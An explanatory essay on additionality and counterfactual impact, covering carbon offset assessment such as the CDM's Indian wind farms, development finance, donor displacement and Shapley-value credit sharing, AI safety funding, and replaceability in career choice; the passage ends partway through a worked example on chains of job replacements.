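# Additionality: would the good have happened anyway?

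## What additionality means and how carbon markets test for it

A benefit is additional if it would not have occurred without the intervention credited with it. Additionality matters to anyone who pays for a good result and wants to know whether the payment produced it. Buyers of carbon offsets depend on it because they pay for a cut in greenhouse gas emissions elsewhere and count it against their own emissions. Development banks apply the same test to their loans. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and working lives, apply it to donations and careers, including careers at AI companies. Carbon markets are a good place to start because regulators there had to write the test down and researchers have since studied how well it worked.

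In 2011 a developer built a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in the Indian state of Gujarat, with support from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). The CDM, a United Nations scheme set up under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, let industrialised countries meet part of their emissions targets by paying for reductions in developing countries. The UN issued one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide a project avoided, and a regulated firm in a richer country could buy the credit and emit a tonne more at home. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2021) use Jangi as their lead example in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, which examines whether the credits changed what developers built.

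Assessors measure an intervention's effect against a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without it. For Jangi, the baseline is a forecast of what the developer and the surrounding grid would have done with no credits to sell. Counterfactual impact is the value of the world if someone takes an action minus its value if they don't. If the developer needed the credit money, the baseline is a grid without the farm, and the impact of the credits is the carbon that the turbines displace. If the developer would have built the farm anyway, it is already in the baseline and the credits don't reduce emissions.

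### Taking away the credits and nothing else

The right comparison for testing whether a project is additional removes only the expected revenue from credits and holds everything else constant, including the developer's other reasons to build. People often compare emissions with what they would have been "in the absence of the project" instead, a framing that Offset Guide's *What Makes a Higher-Quality Carbon Credit?*, an online reference on carbon credits, calls incorrect. Jangi would pass that test, as would nearly any wind farm, because a grid without it would almost certainly burn more fossil fuel. But the test assumes that the farm would not have been built without credits, which is the point in dispute. If it would have been built anyway, the farm is itself the baseline.

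Crediting reductions that would have happened anyway can raise total emissions. Suppose a firm that would otherwise have cut its emissions by 100 tonnes buys 100 credits instead. If 52 of those credits reward reductions that would have happened anyway, the purchase brings about only 48 tonnes of new reductions. Total emissions are then 52 tonnes higher than if the firm had made the cut itself, although the accounts show no change.

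### The usual tests

Nobody can observe what would have happened without carbon credits, so assessors infer it, mainly from four kinds of evidence.

The simplest test is whether the law already requires the project. California requires landfill operators to capture and destroy methane, so they cannot plausibly claim that carbon credits persuaded them to do it. This test assumes that operators would obey the law, so it is only as reliable as enforcement. Passing it also does not prove additionality, because many projects that no law requires would go ahead for other reasons.

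Profit is the main one of those reasons, and investment analysis tests for it. Under the CDM, a renewable energy developer calculated the project's internal rate of return (roughly, the annual yield on the money invested) with and without credit revenue. If the return cleared a benchmark rate only with the credits, the CDM's board judged the project additional. With a benchmark of 12 percent, a wind farm that would earn 11 percent alone and 13 percent with credits passes. If a developer privately forecasts 12.5 percent without credits, a slightly more pessimistic assumption about wind speeds or maintenance costs brings the figure on paper below 12, and that farm passes too.

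Barrier analysis covers projects that look profitable but have been held back by an obstacle, such as rural households' lack of access to loans. The assessor infers that the credits removed the obstacle and that the project would not have gone ahead without them. Common practice analysis checks whether many neighbouring developers already build the same thing without credits. If they do, this developer probably would have too. Of the four tests, this one relies least on the developer's own account.

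The developer's account is the weak point of the procedure. According to the Offset Guide, only the developer can say whether the credits were decisive, and every developer has an incentive to say that they were. Calel and colleagues report that CDM applications often relied on subjective arguments or left out the data behind their calculations, and that the authorities could not verify detailed figures even when developers supplied them. Self-selection makes the problem worse, because developers whose projects need no help have the most to gain from applying. They keep the credit revenue as profit, while developers whose projects would not pay for themselves have to spend some of it covering the shortfall.

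### Indian wind farms

Even if a test is easy to pass, the projects that passed it may have deserved to. To show that some did not, a researcher needs some way to see what a subsidised developer would have done without the subsidy. Calel and colleagues found a way to do this for some wind farms without estimating any farm's profits.

Write V(s, x) for the payoff from a wind farm with characteristics x and subsidy s, and R for the lowest payoff at which a developer will build. Farm n is additional when

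V(s, xₙ) ≥ R > V(0, xₙ).

Once farm n has its subsidy, nobody can observe V(0, xₙ). But suppose another farm, m, was built in the same state and year without credits. Its existence shows that V(0, xₘ) ≥ R. If farm n is at least as large as m, has at least as windy a site and is at least as close to a grid connection, then V(0, xₙ) ≥ V(0, xₘ). So V(0, xₙ) ≥ R, and farm n would have been built without the subsidy. The two farms must share a state and year so that both faced the same electricity prices, taxes and maintenance costs. The authors call subsidized farms like n "blatantly infra-marginal".

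Jangi fails the additionality test. In the same year, a developer finished a 7.5-megawatt wind farm ten miles away at Surajbari without CDM support. Surajbari's expected output per megawatt was about 5 percent lower than Jangi's, and its site was three miles further from the nearest substation, so if it was worth building without that support, Jangi was too.

Calel and colleagues located 1,350 Indian wind farms built between 1992 and 2013. They estimated each site's distance to the grid and used hourly weather data to estimate its wind. For 265 of the 472 farms registered with the CDM, at least one unsubsidised farm was plainly a worse prospect. Those 265 held 52 percent of the credits approved for Indian wind. The journal version (2025) describes the sample as over 1,000 farms and keeps the estimate of at least 52 percent.

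The figure is a minimum because the method can identify a farm as non-additional only if someone built a worse one without credits in the same state and year. Otherwise, a farm that would have been built anyway is counted as possibly additional. Gaps in the list of farms also lower the figure, since each missing farm is either one the method would have identified or one that might have helped identify others.

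The finding is most open to challenge on project size. A 92-megawatt farm needs far more capital than a 7.5-megawatt one, and the authors name land and capital as the main limits on how large developers build. The credits may therefore have secured a loan that the smaller project didn't need. To test versions of this objection, the authors cut the estimated output of CDM farms and raised their connection costs by as much as 20 percent, and the results were qualitatively similar. They also considered the possibility that every farm they had identified as non-additional would have been built smaller without the credits. On that assumption, the CDM, after years of paperwork, selected projects only as well as a lottery among wind farms would have, and on the main estimate it did worse. This comparison is the most damaging result in the paper because it accounts for how difficult the selection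 is.

The authors calculate that if buyers used the credits to emit more, the misallocation in Indian wind alone added 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Each credit from the remaining farms would have to represent 2.12 tonnes of real reductions to make up for it. The authors also apply the 52 percent to the whole CDM and arrive at 6.1 billion tonnes. They chose Indian wind because observers had expected the CDM to do well there, which they considered a generous test. But the 6.1 billion figure deserves less weight, because performance differs so much between types of project that no single sector can represent the rest.

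In VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), the economists Chen, Ryan and Xu matched Chinese manufacturers that had CDM projects, mostly for energy efficiency and the use of waste heat, with similar firms that had none. The registered firms had forecast that their emissions would fall by 20 percent, but over four years they rose by 49 percent. Among firms whose applications were rejected, emissions rose by 25 percent, which suggests that companies tended to apply when they were about to expand. The economists' model attributes 70 percent of the 49 percent rise to this kind of selection. It attributes the rest to the new equipment, which made firms more efficient and so made it worthwhile for them to produce more. The split depends on the model, but the equipment's effect is a problem for any test of additionality, because a firm might have needed the credits to buy the equipment and still have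 emitted more as a result of using it.

### Credits that stand for no reduction

A lack of additionality is only one of the things that can go wrong with a credit. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 14 studies of 2,346 projects, covering almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those issued. It compared the reductions the studies found with the credits the projects had received, and estimated that less than 16 percent of the credits represented real reductions.

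| Project type | Share of credits judged real | What the underlying studies examined |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power (China) | No significant reduction; counted as 0% | Additionality only |
| Improved forest management (US) | No significant reduction; counted as 0% | Logging and carbon storage against similar land |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Stove use, fuel saved and type of wood; in the main study, not additionality |
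| Destruction of SF6, an industrial gas | 16% | Project and baseline emissions |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Forest loss against control areas |
| Destruction of HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production | 68% | Project and baseline emissions |

Credits can fail to represent real emission reductions for reasons other than non-additionality, so the headline figure does not mean that 84 percent of credits are non-additional. The main cookstove study, for example, covered 51 projects and recalculated their savings from how often households used the new stoves, how much fuel they saved and how much of the wood would have grown back. It did not test whether the stoves would have reached those households without credits. If some of the projects were also non-additional, the real figure for cookstoves is below 11 percent. In a separate randomised trial of a CDM stove project in India,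 40 percent of the households that received the new stove went on using the old one. The trial found no significant drop in firewood use, even though the stoves may have been additional, in that nobody else would have handed them out.

The rules for American forest projects could award credits for carbon that would have been stored anyway. They often set a project's baseline at the average amount of carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. Owners who had logged lightly for decades could enrol their land, collect credits for the difference from the average and carry on as before. Owners didn't need to make false statements to do this, because the rule rewarded those who had least to change.

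The two zeros in the table need care, because a study that finds no statistically significant effect has not shown that there is none. Entering such results as zero pulls the overall figure down. The wind entry rests on a study of 1,494 CDM wind projects in China, which found no significant evidence that they were less financially viable than farms built without support. Probst and colleagues left the Indian wind study out of the calculation because it gives only a lower bound on non-additional projects, with no central estimate. Its findings are therefore independent evidence in the same direction as the Chinese study, which gives some support to the zero.

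### Two kinds of screening error

An additionality test can admit a project that would have happened anyway, or it can reject one that needed the money. Making the test stricter reduces the first error but usually increases the second, because no one can directly observe what would have happened without the money.

Suppose 100 projects of equal size apply for credits, and 50 of them are additional. A lenient test admits 45 of the additional projects and 40 of the others, so 47 percent of the credits represent no additional emissions cuts. A strict test admits 20 additional projects and 2 others. That lowers the share of such credits to 9 percent, but 30 projects that would have cut emissions get no funding.

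How strict the test should be depends on who buys the credits. Where the law caps a buyer's emissions, a credit from a non-additional project lets the buyer emit a tonne that nothing offsets, while wrongly rejecting a good project mostly means the buyer pays more for a reduction elsewhere. This argues for a strict test. If a company buys credits voluntarily and would never have cut its own emissions, non-additional credits waste its money, but wrongly rejecting good projects means losing the reductions they would have made. The Offset Guide suggests treating additionality as a risk, based on how likely a project is to be non-additional, even though the programmes that issue credits have to answer yes or no.

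The newest UN rules tend to be strict. Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement created a successor to the CDM, and its Supervisory Body adopted an additionality standard in February 2025. The current version, UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, took effect on 21 May 2026. A project must go beyond what the law requires, avoid locking in carbon-intensive technology, and be one that would not have occurred without the mechanism's incentives. Investment analysis is the default test. Barrier analysis, the easiest test to pass with a persuasive argument, is largely confined to household projects such as cookstoves and to small organisations without access to outside finance. Both also require a common practice check. Projects can instead qualify by meeting performance thresholds, which must be set so that a project that meets them is at least 90 percent likely to be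 additional.

One provision addresses developers' private knowledge of their projects. When developers carry out the investment analysis themselves, their figures must be consistent with those they gave their own management, investors and lenders. This makes it riskier to tell the bank that a site is windy and the regulator that it is not, because the two sets of documents would conflict. It does not help if the bank was also given cautious figures. Carbon Mechanisms' *Key Outcomes of 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* reports that the Supervisory Body added a detailed tool for the analysis in October 2025.

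The change is large for wind farms. UNFCCC's *Electricity generation from renewable sources connected to an electricity system*, in force since 30 July 2026, applies a common practice threshold of 5 percent, or 10 percent in the least developed countries and small island states. In effect, once onshore wind makes up more than that share of the capacity recently added to a grid, new onshore wind farms there can no longer earn credits. Farms that win a government auction for a fixed amount of renewable capacity can't earn them either, presumably because another bidder would have filled the quota. These rules can be applied without knowing anyone's motives, but they will also exclude some farms that needed the money, in countries where wind is common but finance is still hard to get. The Supervisory Body seems to have recognized this problem. According to UNFCCC's *Twenty-second meeting of the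 Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026), it adopted the rules and at the same meeting asked its expert panel to review whether the thresholds were appropriate.

It is too early to know whether the stricter rules work. The first credits in the new market are a poor guide because they come from older projects. Carbon Market Watch's *Out of the frying pan, into the cookstove* (2026) says the first two approved projects, both for cookstoves, massively overestimate their effect on the climate. The campaign group had calculated in 2025 that one CDM stove programme moving into the new market was on course to receive 26 times as many credits as it should. In October 2026 the Supervisory Body approved two new methods for cookstove credits, but Arias, Kumbar and Yang (2026), in *New Rules, Old Questions*, doubt that better accounting will settle how much forest a stove saves. Countries can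 also trade reductions directly under Article 6.2, whose rules set no clear standard for showing additionality (Carbon Market Watch, 2025).

### The double-standard objection

Some critics think the whole effort to test for additionality is misdirected. The law professors James Salzman and David Weisbach argued in 2024 that offsets must meet a standard that other climate subsidies escape. Their complaint has some merit. A tax credit for solar panels also goes to households that would have bought them anyway, and no official asks each household to prove that the credit changed its decision. Economists have studied the same problem in rebates for new technology and tax credits for research. Governments mostly accept these payments as a cost of the policy and ask whether the programme as a whole is worth the money.

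Calel and colleagues give the best reason for treating offsets differently. A subsidy to the wrong project wastes money, but an offset also permits someone else to pollute. In the earlier figures, 52 of every 100 tonnes of reductions would have happened anyway. If a government subsidises those 100 tonnes, emissions still fall by 48 tonnes. If a regulated firm buys them as offsets and emits 100 tonnes in exchange, emissions rise by 52 tonnes.

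The reply is strong for capped firms and weaker for voluntary buyers. If a company buys credits but would have emitted its 100 tonnes anyway, it is in effect paying a subsidy and the 48 tonnes are a gain, so Salzman and Weisbach's comparison is fair to it. The comparison stops being fair if the credits allowed the company to delay cutting its own emissions, and only the company can know whether they did.

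## When another funder would have paid

A wind developer that doesn't need carbon credits builds with its own money. In development finance and philanthropy, the money to replace a loan or grant would often have come from someone else, such as a bank, a government or another donor. When one funder pays first, the other can spend its money on something else, so the effect of the payment includes whatever the other funder does instead.

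### What development banks add

Development finance institutions (DFIs) are public bodies that invest in businesses in poorer countries. They invest about $90 billion a year, mostly on commercial terms, and their government owners usually expect them to cover their own costs. This makes additionality hard to achieve, because a project that can repay a DFI can often repay a private investor too.

A DFI provides financial additionality when it supplies finance that the market would not, and value additionality when it makes a project better than it would otherwise have been. Kenny and Moss (2020), in *What to Do When You Can't Prove DFI Additionality*, give the example of a highway that might go ahead without a DFI. By joining, the DFI could still secure feeder roads to an isolated community and proper compensation for people who lose their homes. It could take credit for those improvements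 but not for the highway.

On the available evidence, development finance institutions are often not essential to the projects they fund. The World Bank Group's evaluators, drawing on project documents and staff, estimated that its private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation, was essential to only 27 percent of its projects from 1996 to 2007. By that estimate, it at most improved the other 73 percent. Staff tend to think their own work necessary, so the 27 percent figure may be too high.

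Researchers have tried to measure financial additionality by checking whether total investment in a country rises when DFIs invest more there. If an extra DFI dollar raises the total by a dollar, it is fully additional, and if the total doesn't change, it has displaced a private dollar. Carter, Van de Sijpe and Calel (2021), in *The Elusive Quest for Additionality*, tested this approach on simulated data. They created projects with known expected returns, let DFIs pick projects within a band of returns until their budget ran out, and let private investors finance any remaining project above a minimum return. Because they set the rules, they knew how much of the DFI money was additional. The standard statistical methods gave misleading answers, even with better data than researchers usually have.

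Researchers can measure investors' expectations only roughly. When a country's prospects improve, DFIs and private investors may both put in more, so total investment rises along with DFI investment even if DFIs are displacing private money. Comparing individual projects doesn't solve the problem. DFI projects can look just like private ones on paper even though no private investor would have funded them. And if DFIs finance every solar farm in a country, they will seem to be funding what private investors wouldn't, even if private investors were ready to build the same farms.

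Carter worked for Britain's DFI when the paper appeared, and it is convenient for a DFI if nobody can prove or disprove additionality. But the paper criticises the institutions' own reporting just as strongly. When a DFI leads a group of lenders, one common method counts all the private money in the loan as "mobilised" by the DFI, which assumes that none of it would have been lent otherwise.

Carter and colleagues propose that a DFI instead use circumstantial evidence to estimate the probability that a project needs the DFI's money, and weigh that probability against the project's other merits. An investment worth 100 with a 30 percent chance of being additional would then rank below one worth 50 with a 90 percent chance, because the expected values are 30 and 45.

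Current reporting is too crude to show which investments needed public money. Rich countries' aid rules now require DFIs to state why each investment is additional, with full compliance due by 2026. Publish What You Fund's *Making additionality count* (2025) examined the data for 2023 and found that Sweden's DFI, Swedfund, had tagged every investment as serving "underserved geographies". That may be true of many of them, but a tag applied to every investment can't distinguish one from another.

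Kenny and Moss would rely less on what applicants write and more on where they choose to borrow. If a DFI offers slightly worse terms than commercial banks, businesses that can borrow from a bank will do so, and those that still apply to the DFI are more likely to need it. Subsidised loans have the opposite effect, because they also attract firms with other options.

### What happens to the displaced money

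A probability of additionality leaves out what the other funder does with the money it saves. Suppose a project is worth V and another funder would have paid for it with probability p. If nobody else would have paid, a grant achieves V. If the other funder would have paid, the project goes ahead either way and the grant achieves U, the value of what that funder does with the freed money. The expected value of the grant is therefore

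(1 − p)V + pU.

With V = 100, p = 0.6 and U = 40, the result is 40 + 24 = 64. A grantmaker who forgot about the other funder would claim 100, and one who treated the freed money as wasted would claim only 40. A project worth 70 that nobody else would support is therefore a better use of the same money.

GiveWell, which researches charities and directs donations to those it finds most cost-effective, calls this kind of displacement funging, from "fungibility", and estimates p and U for its own grants. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) looks at a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine during the rainy season. It estimates the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would step in at 20 percent in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, and 65 percent in Togo. It values the main alternative use of the funder's money at about 14 percent of the programme's own value.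 If the programme is worth 100 in both places, the formula gives about 83 for Sokoto and 44 for Togo.

These probabilities come from conversations with officials, experts and other funders. When a reader asked for the evidence behind them, a GiveWell employee replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has occasionally checked such guesses by finding out what happened to programmes that it or its charities passed over. For example, other funders covered some bed net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded. These checks are the best evidence available, but they may understate displacement if other funders also think less of the programmes that GiveWell rejects.

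Small gifts can displace money within GiveWell too. Suppose GiveWell has $15 million to allocate. Its best option is vitamin A supplements, which need $5 million, and its next best is bed nets, which need $20 million. Someone who gives $50 for vitamin A leaves GiveWell with $50 more for nets. GiveWell therefore publishes the estimated impact of its grants and doesn't try to say what an individual donation achieves.

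Leverage, the opposite of funging, occurs when a grant draws other funders into a programme they would not otherwise have supported. GiveWell explains its accounting with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on pills. This causes the government to spend another $5,000 handing them out, and the combined spending saves 1,000 lives. Without the pills, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

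There are at least three ways to calculate the cost per life:

| Method | Calculation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's costs equally (GiveWell in 2011) | $10,000 ÷ 1,000 | $10 |
| Halve the government's costs, since its money would have done half as much good elsewhere (2014 to 2016) | $7,500 ÷ 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's costs, and subtract the lives the government would have saved (since 2017) | $5,000 ÷ 750 | $6.66 |

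GiveWell chose the third method because it best reflects what the charity changes. 1,000 people live with the charity and 250 without it, so its $5,000 saves 750 lives. Switching from counting all costs equally to this method doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a deworming charity that relies on donated drugs and government spending. It lowered the Against Malaria Foundation's by a fifth, because of the displacement described above.

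The third method is right for the charity's own decision, but the government could use the same reasoning. If it had spent its $5,000 elsewhere, the pills would have stayed in their boxes, so it could also claim the extra 750 lives. Adding the two claims would count those lives twice.

### Two donors who would each pay

Displacement also gives donors a reason to hide their plans. Suppose Alice and Bob are each willing to cover a charity's entire funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob intends to pay, she does better to give elsewhere, and the same is true of Bob if he learns that Alice does. Both may therefore keep quiet and wait. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) recommends that they tell each other the truth and each pay half.

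GiveWell had just faced a real case, in which a donor privately told it of a plan to give $1 million to SCI. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in total, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had subtracted the promised gift from its own fundraising target, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million and the donor would in effect have added nothing. If the donor had not mentioned the gift, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell settled on $6.8 million, halfway between those two outcomes, so that donors would not regret sharing their plans.

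GiveWell also advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, to cover about half of its top charities' funding gaps and leave the rest to other donors. Ben Hoffman's *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism* objects that this makes sense only if those donors would stop giving once they knew that Good Ventures would pay. If they could be trusted to give to other good causes instead, Hoffman argues, Good Ventures should fill the gaps and save more lives now. He also thinks half is too little. Good Ventures could give away about $500 million a year, while GiveWell's other donors gave about $40 million in 2015, so a proportional share would be about 93 percent.

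Hoffman's arithmetic is persuasive, but the case for trust depends on facts about donors that nobody had collected. Hoffman acknowledges this by suggesting a survey. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky had another reason for holding back. Many small donors liked the top charities but were uncomfortable with some of Good Ventures' other grants. If their gifts merely freed money for those grants, they would be paying for work they had not chosen. U in the formula therefore depends on the values of the person doing the calculation.

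Splitting also prevents less displacement than it seems to. Suppose that each year a large donor pays half of the remaining gap, and that any shortfall carries over. An extra dollar from a small donor this year shrinks next year's gap by a dollar, so the large donor gives 50 cents less. The year after, it gives 25 cents less, and so on until its cuts add up to the whole dollar. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) makes this point and notes that one-time opportunities are much less affected, because there is no later gap to shrink.

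### Dividing the credit

Alice and Bob's case is an example of overdetermination, in which each of several causes would have been enough alone. Say the project is worth 100, and ignore for now what happens to the money a donor saves by not paying. If each donor will pay whenever the other doesn't, each has a counterfactual impact of zero. But this is true only while the other is willing to pay, and if both refuse, the world loses 100.

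The Shapley value, from the mathematical theory of cooperation, divides the credit differently. To calculate it, we imagine the contributors joining one at a time in every possible order, and average the difference each one makes. Whichever of Alice and Bob joins first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each gets (100 + 0) ÷ 2 = 50. If the project instead needs both of them, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 100, so each again gets 50. But each donor's counterfactual impact is then 100, and the two impacts add up to twice what the project is worth.

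Shapley values always add up to the total, which makes them attractive for sharing credit or costs. They can also help donors avoid choosing a worse joint plan. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If each expects the other to join the shared project, each counts a counterfactual impact of 15 and neither wants to leave, though separately they would achieve a total of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the shared project and 10 each for the separate ones, which favors the separate projects. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* even calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" where people cooperate.

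But the Shapley value can mislead a donor whose partner has already acted. If Bob has irrevocably paid $1,000 towards the shared project, Alice can complete it and gain 15 or fund her own and gain 10. She should complete it, even though her Shapley value is 7.5 for the shared project and 10 for her own. Defenders of the Shapley value reply that Bob's payment is now a fixed fact, so he should be left out of the calculation. That gives the right answer, but with only Alice left to decide, the Shapley value is the same as counterfactual impact.

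In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) rejects the "share-of-the-total" view, on which each contributor produces an equal part of a joint benefit. In one of his cases, which Adam Carter quotes in *Dilemmas*, a hundred miners are trapped and four people standing on a platform can raise them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, in which case a fifth rescuer would take your place. If you join the other three, your equal share is 25 lives, which looks better than ten. But the miners survive either way, so if you join, ten people die whom you could have saved.

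The Shapley value handles this case better than equal shares do. If you count your ability to save the ten as part of what you bring, your value is 28 if you go to save them and 26 if all five rescuers stand on the platform. This ranks the options correctly, but the values differ by only two lives when the real difference is ten. You also can't calculate them without knowing that 110 people live in one case and 100 in the other, which is already enough to decide.

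Counterfactual impact is therefore the better guide for deciding what to do, provided the donor includes other people's reactions. Supporters of Shapley values are right that donors often leave these out. Large funders watch one another year after year, and one that always waits for others to pay will teach them to wait too. That is a real drawback of waiting, even if it is hard to estimate. Shapley values are more useful earlier, when donors who have not yet committed want to agree on a fair division. For Alice and Bob, they support GiveWell's advice to pay half each.

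### Who pays for AI safety

In AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI, Coefficient Giving is large enough to affect what almost everyone else's money achieves. This grantmaker, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, spends mainly Good Ventures' money. The following figures are from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Many are estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

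| Source | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller sources | About $32 million | About $138 million |

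Coefficient accounts for about 72 percent of the listed money in 2025 and 54 percent of the amount expected in 2026. Much of the apparent change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Excluding the foundation, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62 percent. The table understates how much of the money comes from one couple. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, almost as much as the fund's founding donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

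*Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022), a report for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, models funders with shared aims as a single agent with one budget. If an outsider pays for something the group would have funded, the group moves its money to the best unfunded project, and the outsider's gift is worth whatever that project achieves. This is the displacement formula with p = 1. The model fits fairly well when one funder supplies more than half the money in a field. It fits less well when funders disagree, when they see different proposals, or when a large funder is reluctant to pay a charity's whole budget. In that last case, a small gift can even draw in more money.

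In October 2025 Coefficient Giving encouraged others to give, arguing that adding money to known opportunities was still very valuable. It estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change as to make AI safe. That comparison shows how small the field was, but not whether a donation would displace Coefficient's own money. If Coefficient could afford to fund the same opportunities and chose to wait, part of the effect of an outside gift might be to leave Coefficient more money to spend in later years.

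By 2026 Coefficient's staff were more worried about finding projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to give tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but that most of it is held up because very few people can find and vet projects. The post is a recruitment notice, so Coefficient has reason to stress the shortage of staff. But *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, also from Coefficient, attributes gaps in the field mainly to a lack of promising applications. If both are right, a donation to a well-known organisation is likely to displace other money, and a donor is much more likely to add something by finding a good project that the large funders have missed.

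Organisations that receive grants face the same question about their funders. Abraham Rowe (2025), in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, says that charities he has worked at often got 80 percent or more of their money from one funder. When such a funder is careful, a new project mostly takes money from something nearly as good. Persuading it to move $1 million from work that produces 95 units of value per dollar to work that produces 105 gains 10 million units. Persuading an ordinary foundation to move $1 million from something useless to something that produces 10 units per dollar gains just as much. Rowe concedes that this no longer holds if a large funder is running out of good options, because its next-best grant may then be poor. Coefficient's complaint about applications suggests this may be happening in parts of AI safety.

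Some funders try to use their money to attract other donations instead of replacing them. When Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund, announced its first round in July 2026, Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on other donors matching it. Until they did, each dollar they gave helped meet that condition, though how much this added depends on what Tallinn would otherwise have done with the money.

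The largest change may come from employees of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, which went public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares to charity, which would bring roughly $53 billion in matching shares from the company at $95 a share. The seven founders have also said they will give away 80 percent of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but those pledges are not binding. Nobody knows what share of the money will go to AI safety, but 5 percent of the staff pledges and matches would be $3.8 billion, about twice what all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that nonprofits in fields from global health to animal welfare are also hoping for some of the money.

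Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* predicts that little of their money will reach the accounts from which they will make grants before the second quarter of that year. In December 2025, Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that donations made before this money arrived would do much more good than later ones. He normally gives away half of his income and concluded that he should probably give more that year. Investors were then discussing a $300 billion valuation for Anthropic, a fifth of what it reached when it went public.

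The argument is strongest for work that cannot wait. If a research group will close in February without $50,000, money that arrives in the summer will be too late. But if a project could start just as well in late 2027, a small donor who funds it now may only save the new donors the expense, much as an extra dollar this year shrinks next year's funding gap.

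## What a person adds by taking a job

If one applicant turns down a job, the employer usually offers it to someone else. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work if a given person had not taken the job. In the early 2010s, effective altruists used the idea to argue that a would-be aid worker might do more good by working in a bank and donating part of their salary.

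### Sophie and her replacement

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity doctor in a poor country. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone else, who might save nine lives a week. Sophie's counterfactual impact would then be one life a week.

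MacAskill used this example to support earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Sophie could earn $50,000 a year at the charity, or she could earn an average of $150,000 elsewhere, donate $100,000 and live on the same $50,000. If she didn't take the well-paid job, someone else would, but that person would probably donate very little. Most of her donations, unlike her medical work, would therefore not happen without her.

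He also argued that Sophie's donations could pay for two charity workers, that she could choose the most effective charities instead of one that happened to have a vacancy, and that she could switch causes if the evidence changed. He assumed, conservatively in his view, that her money would pay two people at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened anyway. On those assumptions, earning to give does 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much good as the charity job. Replaceability accounts for only a factor of two, less than the factor of ten from the choice of charity. If Sophie could get a job at one of the excellent charities herself, the advantage would fall from 40 to 4.

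The comparison is also uneven, because it accounts for what would have happened without Sophie's medical work but not for what would have happened without the work her money pays for. The two people hired with her $100,000 would otherwise have done something else, perhaps at another charity, and another funder might have paid them. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex, which affects the estimate of 40 even if, as he says, it doesn't affect the basic philosophical point.

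### The chain of replacements

If Sophie takes the charity job, the person who would otherwise have got it has to do something else. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Benjamin Todd (2012) argues that this sets off a chain of replacements, with each person who moves affecting who gets the next job.

Suppose a field has two posts and three candidates:

| | Post A | Post B | Total value |
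|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie joins the field | Sophie, 10 | Ben, 8 | 18 |
| Sophie stays out | Ben, 9 | Carla, 6 | 15 |

Sophie adds 3 to the field, because she achieves 1 more in post A than Ben would have, and Ben achieves 2 more in post B than Carla would have. Comparing Sophie only with Ben leaves out the gain in post B. To find her effect on the whole world, we also have to subtract what she would have achieved elsewhere and add what Carla achieves after leaving the field.

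The answer changes a lot if nobody else could do post B. Without Sophie, Ben would take post A and leave B empty, so the field would achieve 9 instead of 18. Sophie therefore adds 9, even though Ben could have done her job almost as well. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* makes this point about people with rare skills, who may free a rival to take a job that would otherwise go unfilled. But if Ben would do nothing useful after losing post A, Sophie adds only 1, as in MacAskill's version.

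Nobody can trace a long chain person by person, but there is a shortcut if people are equally productive in every post. Let v₁ be Sophie's output, v₂ the next person's, and so on down to vₙ, the output of the person who ends up without a job. Adding up the gain at each step gives

(v₁ − v₂) + (v₂ − v₃) + … + (vₙ₋₁ − vₙ) = v₁ − vₙ.

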